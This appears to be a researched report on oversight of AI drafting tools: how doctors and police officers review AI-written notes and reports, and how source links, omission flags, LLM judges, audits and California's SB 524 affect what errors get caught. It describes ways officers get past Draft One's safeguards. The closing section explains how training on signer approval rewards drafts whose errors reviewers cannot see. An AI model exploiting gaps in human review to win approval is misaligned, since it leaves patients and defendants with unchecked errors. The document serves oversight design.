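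More careful reading can raise the catch rate only so far. About 46% of the findings that Fox and colleagues sorted could be caught only by a signer who remembered a particular fact, mostly something the patient had said. A doctor who remembered none of those facts but caught every other error would have a catch rate of 54%. If the serious errors at Davis had the same mix of kinds, 2.4 per 100 notes would remain however closely that doctor read.

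Real doctors remember some of those facts and miss some of the easier errors, so their catch rates could be above or below 54%. The calculation is mainly useful for choosing a remedy. If signers could have spotted most of the remaining errors, hospitals should give them more time and fewer drafts in a row. If signers had no way to recognise most of them, the time would be better spent on giving them the source.

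### Planting errors in the reviewer's own conversations

To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers would need a draft whose errors they already knew and a reviewer who had taken part in the conversation. None of the studies described above had both. Biro's portal message experiment used known errors, but the doctors had never spoken to the patients. The Davis doctors reviewed notes of their own visits, but there was no independent list of errors to check their reviews against. Zhou and colleagues had such a list for the dictated notes, but a doctor who dictates has already chosen what to include, so the study could not test whether doctors notice when a draft leaves out a remark.

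The trainee doctors in Biro and colleagues' scribe study came closest to a working doctor's position, because they had read the doctor's part aloud. But they were evaluating the draft for errors, whereas a doctor at the end of a clinic is trying to finish the notes.

A better test is feasible. Murray and colleagues have already had doctors see actors playing patients and complete the notes with a commercial scribe. Researchers could repeat this setup but alter the drafts before the doctors saw them, changing a dose in one, inventing a symptom in another and deleting an allergy from a third. Some doctors would sign straight after the visit and others at the end of a session with several similar patients. Because the patients are actors, a missed error would harm nobody. Planting errors in real patients' notes would be much riskier, since the clinic would have to be sure it had removed every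 error before anyone relied on the notes.

If researchers planted errors in a quarter of the drafts, the doctors would soon become suspicious and check more closely than usual. If they planted errors in one in 19, the rate at Davis, the study would need about 1,900 drafts to give doctors 100 chances to catch an error.

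## Whether access to the recording and the first draft makes review effective

If signers miss errors because they have forgotten the conversation, an obvious remedy is to let them review it. Replaying all of it takes as long as the visit did, so designers have looked for ways to take signers straight to the relevant passages.

### How a source link works

A source link connects a statement in the draft to the source passage it is based on. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) built such links for summaries of medical notes. A language model writes the summary, splits it into short claims, and matches each claim to a passage in the source. The summary and the source appear side by side, and pointing at a claim highlights the matching passage. With a recorded conversation, the signer could also play the few seconds of audio that match the claim.

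The model finds the passages to link after it has written the summary, so a link doesn't record where a claim came from, and the link can be wrong. Clinical informatics fellows checked 159 links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. The incorrect links arose largely because the claims themselves were hallucinations.

Links to the source work best when the linked passage plainly fails to support the statement. *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), an analysis of a police-report bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes such a case from medicine. An AI system called a patient with HIV an "intravenous drug user" because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. Anyone who followed a link from that phrase to the patient's remark would have seen the mistake at once.

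Links would help Dr Amin with some errors more than others.

| Error in the draft | What the link opens | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| "On examination: left heel red" | Mrs Cole describing her own heel | Yes |
| "Metformin 500 mg twice daily" | Dr Amin doubling the dose, or Mrs Cole saying what she takes now | Only if it opens the first passage |
| No mention of penicillin | Nothing, because there is no statement to link from | No |

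The dose is harder to check because Mrs Cole did say that she takes 500 mg, so a link to that remark would seem to confirm the error. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists "preservation of an earlier statement after later correction" among their predictable faults. A safer link would open every passage about metformin and mark the latest one.

Reviewers also need the audio to catch some errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists working in Dutch report that their AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and nebivolol, a heart drug, into "patient reports no fun". A signer who checked only the transcript would see the same wrong words.

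### Marking what the draft leaves out

To find omissions, software has to start from the source and look for passages that the draft doesn't cover. Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool has a simple version of this. Holding down a key highlights every source passage with a counterpart in the summary, so the passages without highlighting are the ones left out. But a summary rightly leaves out most of a conversation, so the signer would have to search through greetings and small talk to find an omitted mention of penicillin.

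Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add a judgement of importance. A language model scores each source sentence on how much it matters and how likely it is that the summary lacks it. The tool marks a sentence when both scores are high enough:

importance ≥ τ and non-coverage ≥ γ

The researchers set the thresholds τ and γ using documents in which a stronger model had already labelled the omissions, so that the tool should leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unmarked on average. For conversations between doctors and patients, it marked 29% of the source sentences and caught 89% of the omissions. In one dialogue, it marked six of 38 turns, including both that contained information missing from the summary. Scoring a conversation cost about three US cents.

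On long hospital records, the tool had to mark more than 60% of the sentences to meet its target, so the signer would still have to read most of the record. Whether the tool meets the 15% limit also depends on who decides what counts as an omission. When two clinicians labelled a small set of conversations, the tool left unmarked 7% of the omissions one clinician identified and 21% of those the other identified.

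Mrs Cole's remark about penicillin should score high on both measures, and Dr Amin would see it among a few marked lines. It is less certain that a busy signer would act on it. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians, all co-authors, carry out 75 reviews, about half of them with marks. The clinicians read the source, highlighted important content missing from the summary, and edited the summary.

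| Measure | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or the tool marked | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The first row gives the study's main result, which counts a mark as a success even if the clinician ignored it. The increase in the second row could be due to chance (P = .08). Clinicians highlighted only about half of the passages the tool had marked. When a language model compared the summaries before and after editing, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points in both groups. So the marks showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no sign that they made the finished summaries more complete. False alarms may be part of the reason, since fewer than one in five marks pointed to a true omission.

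In the reviews without marks, clinicians had the whole source on the screen and were looking for omissions, but they highlighted only half of them. One clinician found 20%, while the others found 63% and 70%. They may have disagreed with the model about what mattered, but the result suggests that opening the transcript is not enough.

### What readers do with links

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested source links with 20 members of the public, who answered questions about medical notes. When the summaries contained real hallucinations, readers answered correctly 12.5% of the time without links and 70% with them, or about 5 and 28 answers out of 40. Answering was also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. Readers were about equally confident either way, so those without links had little idea how often they were wrong.

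That is a large effect, but every question concerned a passage with a hallucination, so readers knew where to look. A signer has to decide which of perhaps 40 statements to check. The notes were also short, at around 300 words.

The form of the evidence matters too. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about science articles, 30% of which were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the groups made different mistakes. Irons and colleagues report how often each group was right and how often it accepted an answer. The difference between those two rates equals the wrong answers that people caught minus the wrong answers they missed, which gives

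share of wrong answers caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and are approximate.

| Evidence | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 40% | 98% |

People who saw an explanation worked fastest and missed most of the errors. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. Still, a scribe that links each statement to the speaker's words is safer than one that explains why the statement is right.

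Irons and colleagues also excluded people who didn't open the evidence, so their figures show the effect of links only on people who use them. In ordinary use, few people do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with citations and found that they checked 193 of 1,976 (9.8%). Citations made people trust the answers more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that, even on the best one, users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people who saw broken or irrelevant references showed no significant loss of trust.

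These people were asking a chatbot questions. They weren't signing a record or risking harm to a patient, so clinicians may well open more links. But a signer who opened 22% of the links at random and caught 81% of the errors behind them would catch only 18% of the errors that links could expose. A note with a link on every line could also look better checked than it is.

Opening every link isn't realistic either. At 33 seconds each, checking 40 statements would take 22 minutes, longer than many of the visits. Someone who took part in the conversation should be quicker, but even at ten seconds each, the check would take almost seven minutes. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors rated AI drafts about as good as their own reports in 24 cases, but reviewing took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

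NYU Langone added links from each fact to its source after its pilot found more inaccuracies in summaries that began as AI drafts. William Small, who led the study, told Becker's Hospital Review that AI can "convince clinicians" that its output is correct. The links are a sensible response, but the hospital has not reported whether they reduce errors. It planned a randomised trial in which only some clinicians would have the summary tool, which would test the tool as a whole. To measure the effect of the links, the hospital would need to give every clinician the tool but only half of them the links.

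### Blanks, planted errors and required answers

Other designs block approval until the signer does something, rather than relying on the signer's curiosity. Draft One, for example, puts bracketed blanks in its reports, and an officer who tries to submit a report with a blank still in it gets an error message. Axon calls the blanks "a proofreading safeguard" and a way to reduce hallucinations, because it instructs the model to leave a blank where a required detail, such as a suspect's height, is missing. In the dictation study, a similar block would have stopped doctors from signing the sixteen notes that still contained the transcriptionists' question marks.

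Axon's claim is plausible, since a model that can leave a blank should be less likely to invent something. But Axon supports it only by describing the design and gives no error rates. Blanks also draw attention only to details the software has marked as missing. Where the model has written "into his waistband", there is no blank to prompt the officer to check. Officers can also get past a blank without supplying the fact. EFF notes that they can quickly delete it, and an officer who doesn't remember the suspect's height can guess.

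Checks that use planted errors are even easier to pass. According to Axon, these absurd sentences, such as one about a game of rock-paper-scissors deciding a suspect's fate, appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report. An officer can spot one while skimming, remove it, and may then feel that the reading is done. The other safeguards also have gaps. In one version of the product, officers can copy up to half the draft in short pieces before they have to sign the acknowledgement. An officer whose department bars the tool for felonies can change the charge level and try again, although the audit trail records the change. EFF also found that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

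Requiring the signer to answer a question about a high-risk fact is more promising, because it directs effort to where serious errors are common. In their census, Fox and colleagues found errors concentrated in allergies and medication, invented patient identities, and physical examinations recorded for telephone consultations. A scribe could require answers about these before accepting a signature. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* similarly recommends targeted review of predictable faults. Neither source tested such a step, so its effect on errors is unknown.

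How well the question works would probably depend on its wording. If Dr Amin's screen shows "Allergies: none recorded" with a box to tick, the quickest response is to tick it. If it shows "Did the patient mention any allergy or drug reaction?", Dr Amin has to think about the call, though "no" is still an easy answer. The software could also list every passage in which someone mentioned a drug or a reaction, whether or not the draft covers it. The list would include both the penicillin and the new metformin dose, and Dr Amin could read it in about a minute. A long checklist would be less effective, because people soon learn to click through it.

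### Who wrote which sentence

The recording shows what happened in the conversation, while comparing the first draft with the signed version shows what the software wrote and what the signer changed.

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation, based on public records and Axon's manuals, that found Draft One kept neither its first draft nor any later version. An officer who pasted the text into another records system and closed the window left no record of which words came from the software. The logs recorded little beyond the officer's request for a draft and signed acknowledgement. Police could find AI-assisted reports by keyword only if their department required a disclosure in the text. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required one and found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months.

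Axon had already defended its decision not to store the draft. One of its product managers said the company wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. Another executive compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report while typing it. EFF replied that a word processor holds one person's work, whereas Draft One combines the work of a company's software and an officer. EFF campaigns against the technology, but its reply is sound on this point, because when an officer writes a report unaided, everyone knows who wrote any sentence that turns out to be wrong.

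### California's law

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Vince (2025), in *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*, reported. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces, has four main requirements for a police report written wholly or partly with AI:

- The report must name each AI program and state prominently that police used AI to write it.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts "are true and correct".
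- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage behind the report.

The law also limits what suppliers may do with the data, and provides that a draft does not count as the officer's statement.

The required signature commits the officer to a stronger claim than Axon's standard wording, which refers to the officer's "recollection". But the law doesn't require the officer to look at the footage before signing, or the agency to keep the footage itself, so an audit trail could refer to a recording that no longer exists.

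A saved first draft helps with the problem that worried prosecutors in Seattle, which was that an officer could not show that the software had made a mistake. If a false sentence is in the report but not in the first draft, the officer added it. If it is in both, it was there before the officer began editing. Even then, the software may not have caused the error, because the sentence may come from details the officer typed or dictated beforehand, which Axon doesn't store.

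An earlier version of the bill, available on LegiPlex, would have required keeping every draft and every change. Another, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, would have required the audit trail to name anyone who changed the report. The final law dropped both requirements. The missing drafts are a limited loss, because comparing the first and last texts still shows what the officer corrected overall. Neither that comparison nor a full editing history can show whether the officer read the sentences that stayed the same.

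The Peace Officers Research Association of California opposed the bill, arguing that defence lawyers would use the disclosure to cast doubt on sound reports, that record-keeping would be costly, and that the definition of AI might cover spell-checkers. The enacted definition is narrower than the association feared, since it refers to systems that draft reports from camera recordings or use generative AI to enhance dictated ones. The objection about defence lawyers is stronger, because jurors can learn from the label that AI was involved but not whether it got anything wrong. The kept draft partly answers this objection, because an officer can use it to show how carefully they corrected the text.

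Until October 2025, Utah was the only state that required police to disclose their use of AI in reports, according to Kiowa County Press. When police disclose AI use, a judge knows to ask questions about the report. California's requirement to keep the first draft lets the judge look for answers in that draft.

When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, did not keep what the law required. Axon responded with a feature that saves the original draft. The feature is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on to comply. Axon says the default avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. A second setting deletes each draft along with its footage. Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than footage, as a California department might.

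Saved drafts could also help improve the software. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes an analysis that compares drafts with submitted reports, and says this comparison shows how accurate the drafts are. But it can count only the errors that officers corrected. Errors that everyone missed can't be identified without the footage.

### Whether to keep medical recordings

In medicine, the main dispute is about whether to keep the recording, and the case for deleting it is strong. A recording contains far more than a note, including the patient's voice, remarks about relatives who never agreed to take part, and things both speakers would rather forget. A patient who agreed to be recorded so that a note could be written hasn't necessarily agreed to years of storage. Every stored recording could leak, and a supplier might want to use it for other purposes. The California committee raised that second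 concern about police recordings, while noting it had no evidence of such misuse by report-writing tools. Patients who know a recording will be kept may also be less frank about drugs, sex or violence at home, which would make the note worse however well anyone checked it.

Doctors may also fear that a patient's lawyer will search the recording for a careless phrase. But if a patient denies having heard a warning, the recording may be the only proof that the doctor gave it. Deleting the recording removes evidence that could help either side, including a patient whose allergy the note left out.

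These arguments concern what happens after sign-off and are not reasons to hide the source from the signer beforehand. Dr Amin's practice deletes recordings when the doctor signs, so the audio of Mrs Cole's call still existed while Dr Amin was reading the draft, but the software didn't show it. A practice could offer links and mark uncovered passages without keeping recordings longer than it does now.

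Keeping recordings for a short period after signing is harder to justify on privacy grounds, but patients can dispute a note only after they have seen it, and the practice needs some recordings to learn how often its signers miss errors. It could keep every recording for a few weeks, or keep a random sample for longer with the patients' consent.

Some compromises would lose the most important evidence. A practice that kept only the transcript would avoid storing voices, but nobody could tell later that the software had misheard a drug's name. A practice that kept only the clips behind each statement in the note would store very little, but it would delete Mrs Cole's remark about penicillin, because the note doesn't mention it.

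## Whether automated checks and audit samples can carry the load

While the recording or transcript still exists, software can compare it with the draft far faster than a person can. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such tools in healthcare, describes a language model that took 22 seconds to grade each summary of a patient's records, compared with about ten minutes for doctors, and gave grades that closely matched theirs. An organisation could run a check like this on every draft before sign-off and have people audit a sample of signed notes afterwards. Patients can look for errors too.

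### How software checks a statement

An LLM judge is a language model that checks or grades another model's output. In the simplest design, it receives the transcript and the draft together and returns a verdict or score. Other designs split the draft into short statements and check each one against the source.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks hospital summaries statement by statement. Search software finds up to 50 facts in the patient's record relevant to each statement, and a language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the final test set of 13,070 statements about 100 patients, each labeled by at least three clinicians. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical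 Records* (2026), the system agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5%.

This doesn't show that the software is better than a clinician. The 88.5% compares one clinician with another, and either may be wrong. The researchers compared the software with the clinicians' majority verdict, which is less likely to be wrong. Suppose there were only two possible labels and each clinician independently chose the right one 93.9% of the time. Two clinicians would then agree on

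0.939² + 0.061² = 88.5%

of statements. A clinician who was right 93.9% of the time would be about as good as the software.

High overall agreement can also hide poor performance on the statements that matter most. If 90% of a draft's statements are supported, software that approved every statement would score 90%. Clinicians also found it hard to agree on unsupported statements. In the 2025 version of the study, their agreement fell to about a third on statements in AI-written summaries that at least one of them had labelled as not supported. Some of that drop is inevitable, because this group includes many of the statements they disagreed on.

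The system did worse on summaries written by doctors, who had used facts from bedside conversations and from notes missing from the test records. Chung and colleagues warn that the same could happen when a doctor edits an AI draft. A scribe's checker might similarly flag a doctor's own examination findings, which are among the most useful things someone who was present can add.

For drafts based on conversations, Bedi and colleagues tested a tool that flags unsupported sentences as well as omissions. It flagged 13.7% of sentences and caught 87.5% of the unsupported ones. Only about 4.4% of sentences were unsupported, so roughly one flag in four was correct. A doctor would have about four sentences to check in each draft, which is manageable.

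### Why omissions are harder for a judge to find

Like a source link, a judge that looks up each statement in a draft cannot reveal omissions, because an omission leaves no statement to look up. To find omissions, the judge has to start from the conversation, pick out what matters and check whether the draft contains it, which VeriFact does not do.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much harder it is. They also conducted the census of three commercial scribes, and one of the LLM judges they tested came from their own company's product.

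The researchers needed notes with a known gap. Public collections of consultations include notes by clinicians, but all 98 notes the team audited differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. The team therefore used language models to list the facts in each transcript and correct the notes to match. They then removed one fact from each of 293 copies and added or changed one in each of 202 others. Removing a fact completely was difficult because it could appear in several places in a note, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification.

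In one test, a judge scored the altered and intact versions of each note separately, and the researchers counted how often the altered version scored lower. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight simple designs, judges reached 79% to 94% when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% when one was missing.

A clinic has no complete version of a note to compare it with, so it needs to know how often an automated judge flags notes with omissions and how often it flags complete ones. A judge that gave scores and combined eight attempts flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts and was told to check for completeness flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but also 32.1% of the complete ones.

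Changing the instructions helped little. The company's own judge had instructions not to count omissions as errors, and deleting those instructions did not improve detection. Telling it to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

Other research also suggests that LLM judges are poor at assessing completeness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that judges were close to chance, or only a little above it, at telling complete medical chatbot answers from incomplete ones. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a judge agreed with an eye specialist much more closely on the accuracy of chatbot answers than on their completeness (kappa 0.79 against 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A junior doctor and the specialist also agreed less on completeness, so part of the difficulty is that people differ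 about what an answer should contain.

### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the software turned one open question, "Is anything missing?", into many specific ones. Fox and colleagues built a checker that works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by how much their loss would matter.
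3. The checker looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. It flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent, and names that fact.

The last step matters because an average would hide a single missing fact. With about 38 facts on the list, one omission lowers coverage by less than three percentage points. On a smaller set of notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

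The researchers also tested a single prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, that tells the model to list the facts and check each one. It worked only when the model could reason at length. It caught more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, $0.046 a note instead of $0.45. But it returns only a score, so the doctor learns that something may be missing but not what it is.

The table compares these methods with the simple scoring judge. The last two columns come from 261 real scribe notes in the census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no errors found.

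| Method | Test notes with an omission flagged | Complete test notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no known error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scoring judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact checker | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single optimised prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both new methods flagged far more of the real notes, whether or not the census had found an omission. Real notes leave out more than one fact, and the census applied a strict standard, so some apparent false alarms may be genuine omissions. When the fact-by-fact checker flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified the same missing fact as the census had about three times in four.

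With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the real notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. Suppose, as in the census, that about 15 notes in 100 have an omission. The prompt would flag

15 × 0.322 = 4.8 notes with an omission

85 × 0.052 = 4.4 notes without a known one

A doctor could easily recheck nine notes and would find omissions in about five, while ten others would not be flagged. The researchers chose this threshold using the same notes, so it may perform worse elsewhere.

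Both methods nearly always failed when a fact was missing from the section where it belonged but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the fact-by-fact checker flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. These gaps matter mainly to a reader who checks only that section. Checking each section separately might help, though Fox and colleagues did not test that.

Better models will probably raise these figures. With a simple prompt, a judge from Google's Gemini family caught about 20% of the test notes with omissions and flagged fewer than 4% of complete ones. It was still much better at finding added or changed facts than missing ones.

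### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

A checker that reads the same transcript as the scribe will miss any word that the speech recognition misheard, as would a signer with only the transcript. Fox and colleagues had a similar problem when they built their fact lists. On real recordings, 19 of the first 57 lists had serious faults, partly because the model turned garbled speech into definite facts. After several corrections, four of the 57 still failed.

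A checker that uses the patient's record has a similar weakness. VeriFact treats the record as true, so an old mistake in it can make a new one look correct. Mrs Cole's record lists her previous dose of metformin, so a check against it could mark "500 mg twice daily" as supported, even though that is the error Dr Amin needs to find.

The checker may also have the same biases as the model that wrote the summary. In the 2025 version, Chung and colleagues used the same language model to write and judge the summaries, though with different instructions. A model that tends to treat a passing remark about penicillin as unimportant may omit it from both the summary and the list of facts to check.

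Using several different models can reduce such errors. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, panels of models checked summaries of cancer research. Larger panels wrongly passed a smaller proportion of the claims that experts considered unsupported. But adding models doesn't help if they are all given the same faulty transcript. To catch speech-recognition errors, an organisation would have to return to the audio. It could run a second speech recogniser and have someone listen wherever the two transcripts disagree about a drug or a number. This would reduce the errors but not eliminate them, because both recognisers can make the same mistake on a mumbled word.

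A machine's approval can also make the signer less careful. As an illustration, suppose a doctor working alone catches 30% of omissions, and a checker flags 25% of them. If the doctor corrects everything the checker flags and remains as careful with the rest, together they catch

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 47.5%

If the doctor relaxes and catches only 5% of what the checker missed, the total is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 28.8%

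which is slightly worse than the doctor alone. In the small study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians showed no overall sign of relaxing, since they highlighted at least as many omissions with the tool's marks as without them. But that doesn't show how carefully they read the unmarked passages, and finding omissions was their task, whereas a busy doctor may only want to finish the note. A product can lower the risk by showing possible errors without ever marking a note as verified. An absence of flags would then mean only that the software had found nothing, and the screen could remind the doctor that it misses most omissions.

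### What a clean sample of 300 notes means

An audit sample can show an organisation how many errors remain after the software and the signer have both had their chance. Suppose auditors choose 300 signed notes at random, compare each with its recording and find no serious errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99^300 = 4.9%

Suppose an organisation checks a random sample of 300 signed notes against their full sources and finds no serious errors. If 1% of all its signed notes contained a serious error, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. The organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its signed notes contain a serious error. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of notes checked gives roughly this upper limit, an approximation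 known as the rule of three.

| Notes checked | Serious errors found | True rate probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

The size of the organisation hardly matters, because a sample of 300 notes gives almost as much information about a million notes as about 10,000. But the notes must be chosen at random, and their recordings must still exist. If doctors choose which notes to submit, the calculation is invalid.

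It also assumes that the auditors find every serious error. If they find only half, a clean sample of 300 shows that the true rate is probably below 2%. Auditors could realistically miss that many omissions. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who reviewed summaries without help highlighted only about half of the omissions, even with the source on the screen.

Replaying 300 conversations of 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, and comparing them with the notes adds more. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a thorough human check. In that study, 50 doctors reviewed 450 AI-written notes of simulated consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted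 as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

| Type of error | Sentences affected | Rate | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1.47% | 84 | 19 |
| Omission | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 3.45% | 286 | 64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, and more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because the two are shares of different totals. An audit that checked only the sentences in the notes would have missed all the omissions.

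The error counts also changed sharply with the software's instructions. In sets of 25 notes, one revised prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10. Another design extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Listing facts first made the notes worse in this system, even though it helped Fox and colleagues with checking. An audit completed before a supplier's update may be a poor guide to the notes produced after it.

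### Why an audit protects no particular patient

An organisation that signs 10,000 notes a month and audits 300 of them leaves 97% unchecked. If its true rate of serious errors is 0.9%, about 90 patients a month will have one in their notes, and the auditors will see only two or three of them. Even those patients may already have received the wrong treatment. The audit is useful mainly for prompting the organisation to make changes, such as adjusting the scribe's settings, adding a question about allergies or withdrawing the product.

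An overall rate can also hide a problem with one doctor or one clinic. If the 300 notes come from 30 doctors, each contributes about ten. If one doctor has serious errors in 10% of their notes, there is a 35% chance that none of their sampled notes will contain one.

Auditors use their time better when they check more of the notes that are likely to contain errors. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 notes involve a new drug, a changed dose or an interpreter, and that 4% of these have a serious error, compared with 0.25% of the rest. The overall rate is then 1%.

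| How auditors choose 300 notes | Serious errors they can expect to find |
|---|---|
| All at random | 3 |
| 240 from the high-risk group and 60 from the rest | 9.8 |

The second method finds about three times as many errors to learn from. But 9.8 errors in 300 notes is 3.3%, which would greatly exaggerate the overall rate. To correct for this, the organisation has to weight each group by its share of all notes:

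overall rate = 0.2 × rate in the high-risk group + 0.8 × rate in the rest

The organisation also needs to keep checking some ordinary notes at random, because its idea of what is risky may be wrong. Flags from an LLM judge can help choose the high-risk group, and a random sample of unflagged notes then shows how much the judge misses. The organisation could check the highest-risk notes before sign-off, when the check can still protect the patient.

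### Patients as checkers

Patients know their own allergies, medicines and family history, which are among the facts that signers find hardest to verify. In the United States, most patients can read their visit notes online. In 2020 Bell and colleagues published a survey of 22,889 patients at three American health systems who had read at least one note in the previous year. About 21% said they had found a mistake, and about 42% of those considered it serious. The most common serious mistakes were in diagnoses, medical history and medication.

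These were mistakes as patients saw them, and only about a fifth of the patients invited had responded. In an earlier study by Bell and colleagues, published in 2017, patients at one health system submitted 260 reports about their notes through an online form. About a fifth described a possible mistake, including important information missing from the note. In that study, clinicians also reviewed the safety concerns and considered 64% of them definite or possible.

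Patients are therefore a useful but patchy check. In the 2017 study, fewer than half of the patients read their notes, and about one reader in twelve used the form. People who are very ill, have no internet access or don't read the language of the note are least able to help. Patients in both studies also read notes written before AI scribes were common. Patients can also be wrong, and may dispute a correct but unwelcome diagnosis.

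To correct a signed note, the doctor normally adds a dated amendment and leaves the original visible, so that later readers can see what colleagues relied on at the time. American patients have a legal right to request a correction, and the provider generally has 60 days to respond. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, though the patient can then have a statement of disagreement added. If the practice has deleted the recording, it may have to weigh the patient's memory against the doctor's when it makes the initial decision.

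By then the error may have spread to later notes and referrals, and correcting the first note doesn't necessarily correct the rest. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) proposes that researchers follow errors from the visit through every later use, including by other AI tools, and find out whether anyone corrected them.

An earlier check would avoid much of this. Before signing, Dr Amin's practice could send Mrs Cole a short message listing her medicines, new doses and allergies, and ask whether anything was wrong or missing. She could answer in less than a minute. A full note sent a week later would take her longer to read and might come too late to prevent harm.

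### Why defendants are in a weaker position

A patient and a doctor usually both want an accurate record. But a defendant and a police officer may be on opposite sides of a case, so a court or prosecutor may dismiss the defendant's correction as self-serving. Prosecutors may also be able to use a correction such as "I reached toward my waistband, not into it" against the defendant as a statement about the incident, so a defence lawyer will often advise saying nothing.

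Patients can often read a clinical note within days, but a defendant may not see the police report until after a judge has relied on it to set bail. Many defendants plead guilty, and in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) the Supreme Court held that, before a plea, the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose evidence that undermines a witness's credibility. Defendants have no general right to have an officer's report amended. They can challenge it in court, where a lawyer can compare it with the body-camera footage if the defence has the footage and time to watch it.

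Victims and other witnesses are more like patients, and the Hertfordshire pilot let them correct their statements before signing. For defendants, it is safer for someone else to compare the report with the footage before prosecutors file charges. Police departments usually have the recording, so they could make this comparison in every case that depends on a few disputed words and audit a random sample of the rest.

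## What happens when human approval is used to train the summariser

A supplier that can see which drafts its users sign, edit or rate can train the next version of its software on that information. An error that gets past one doctor can then affect other doctors' patients, because the training treats the signed note as a good one. How much this matters depends on what the supplier rewards and how much of the source the reviewers could check.

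### How approval becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people first judge a set of the model's outputs. Because people are too slow and expensive to judge every output, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. This makes the first model better at producing outputs that the judges approve, but approval matches truth only where the judges can tell whether an output is true.

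Suppose a company gives a draft one point if the doctor signs it unchanged and none if the doctor edits it. Two drafts of Mrs Cole's call are identical except that one includes her reaction to penicillin. Dr Amin has forgotten the remark and would sign either draft. Both earn one point, so the training does not teach the model to include the allergy.

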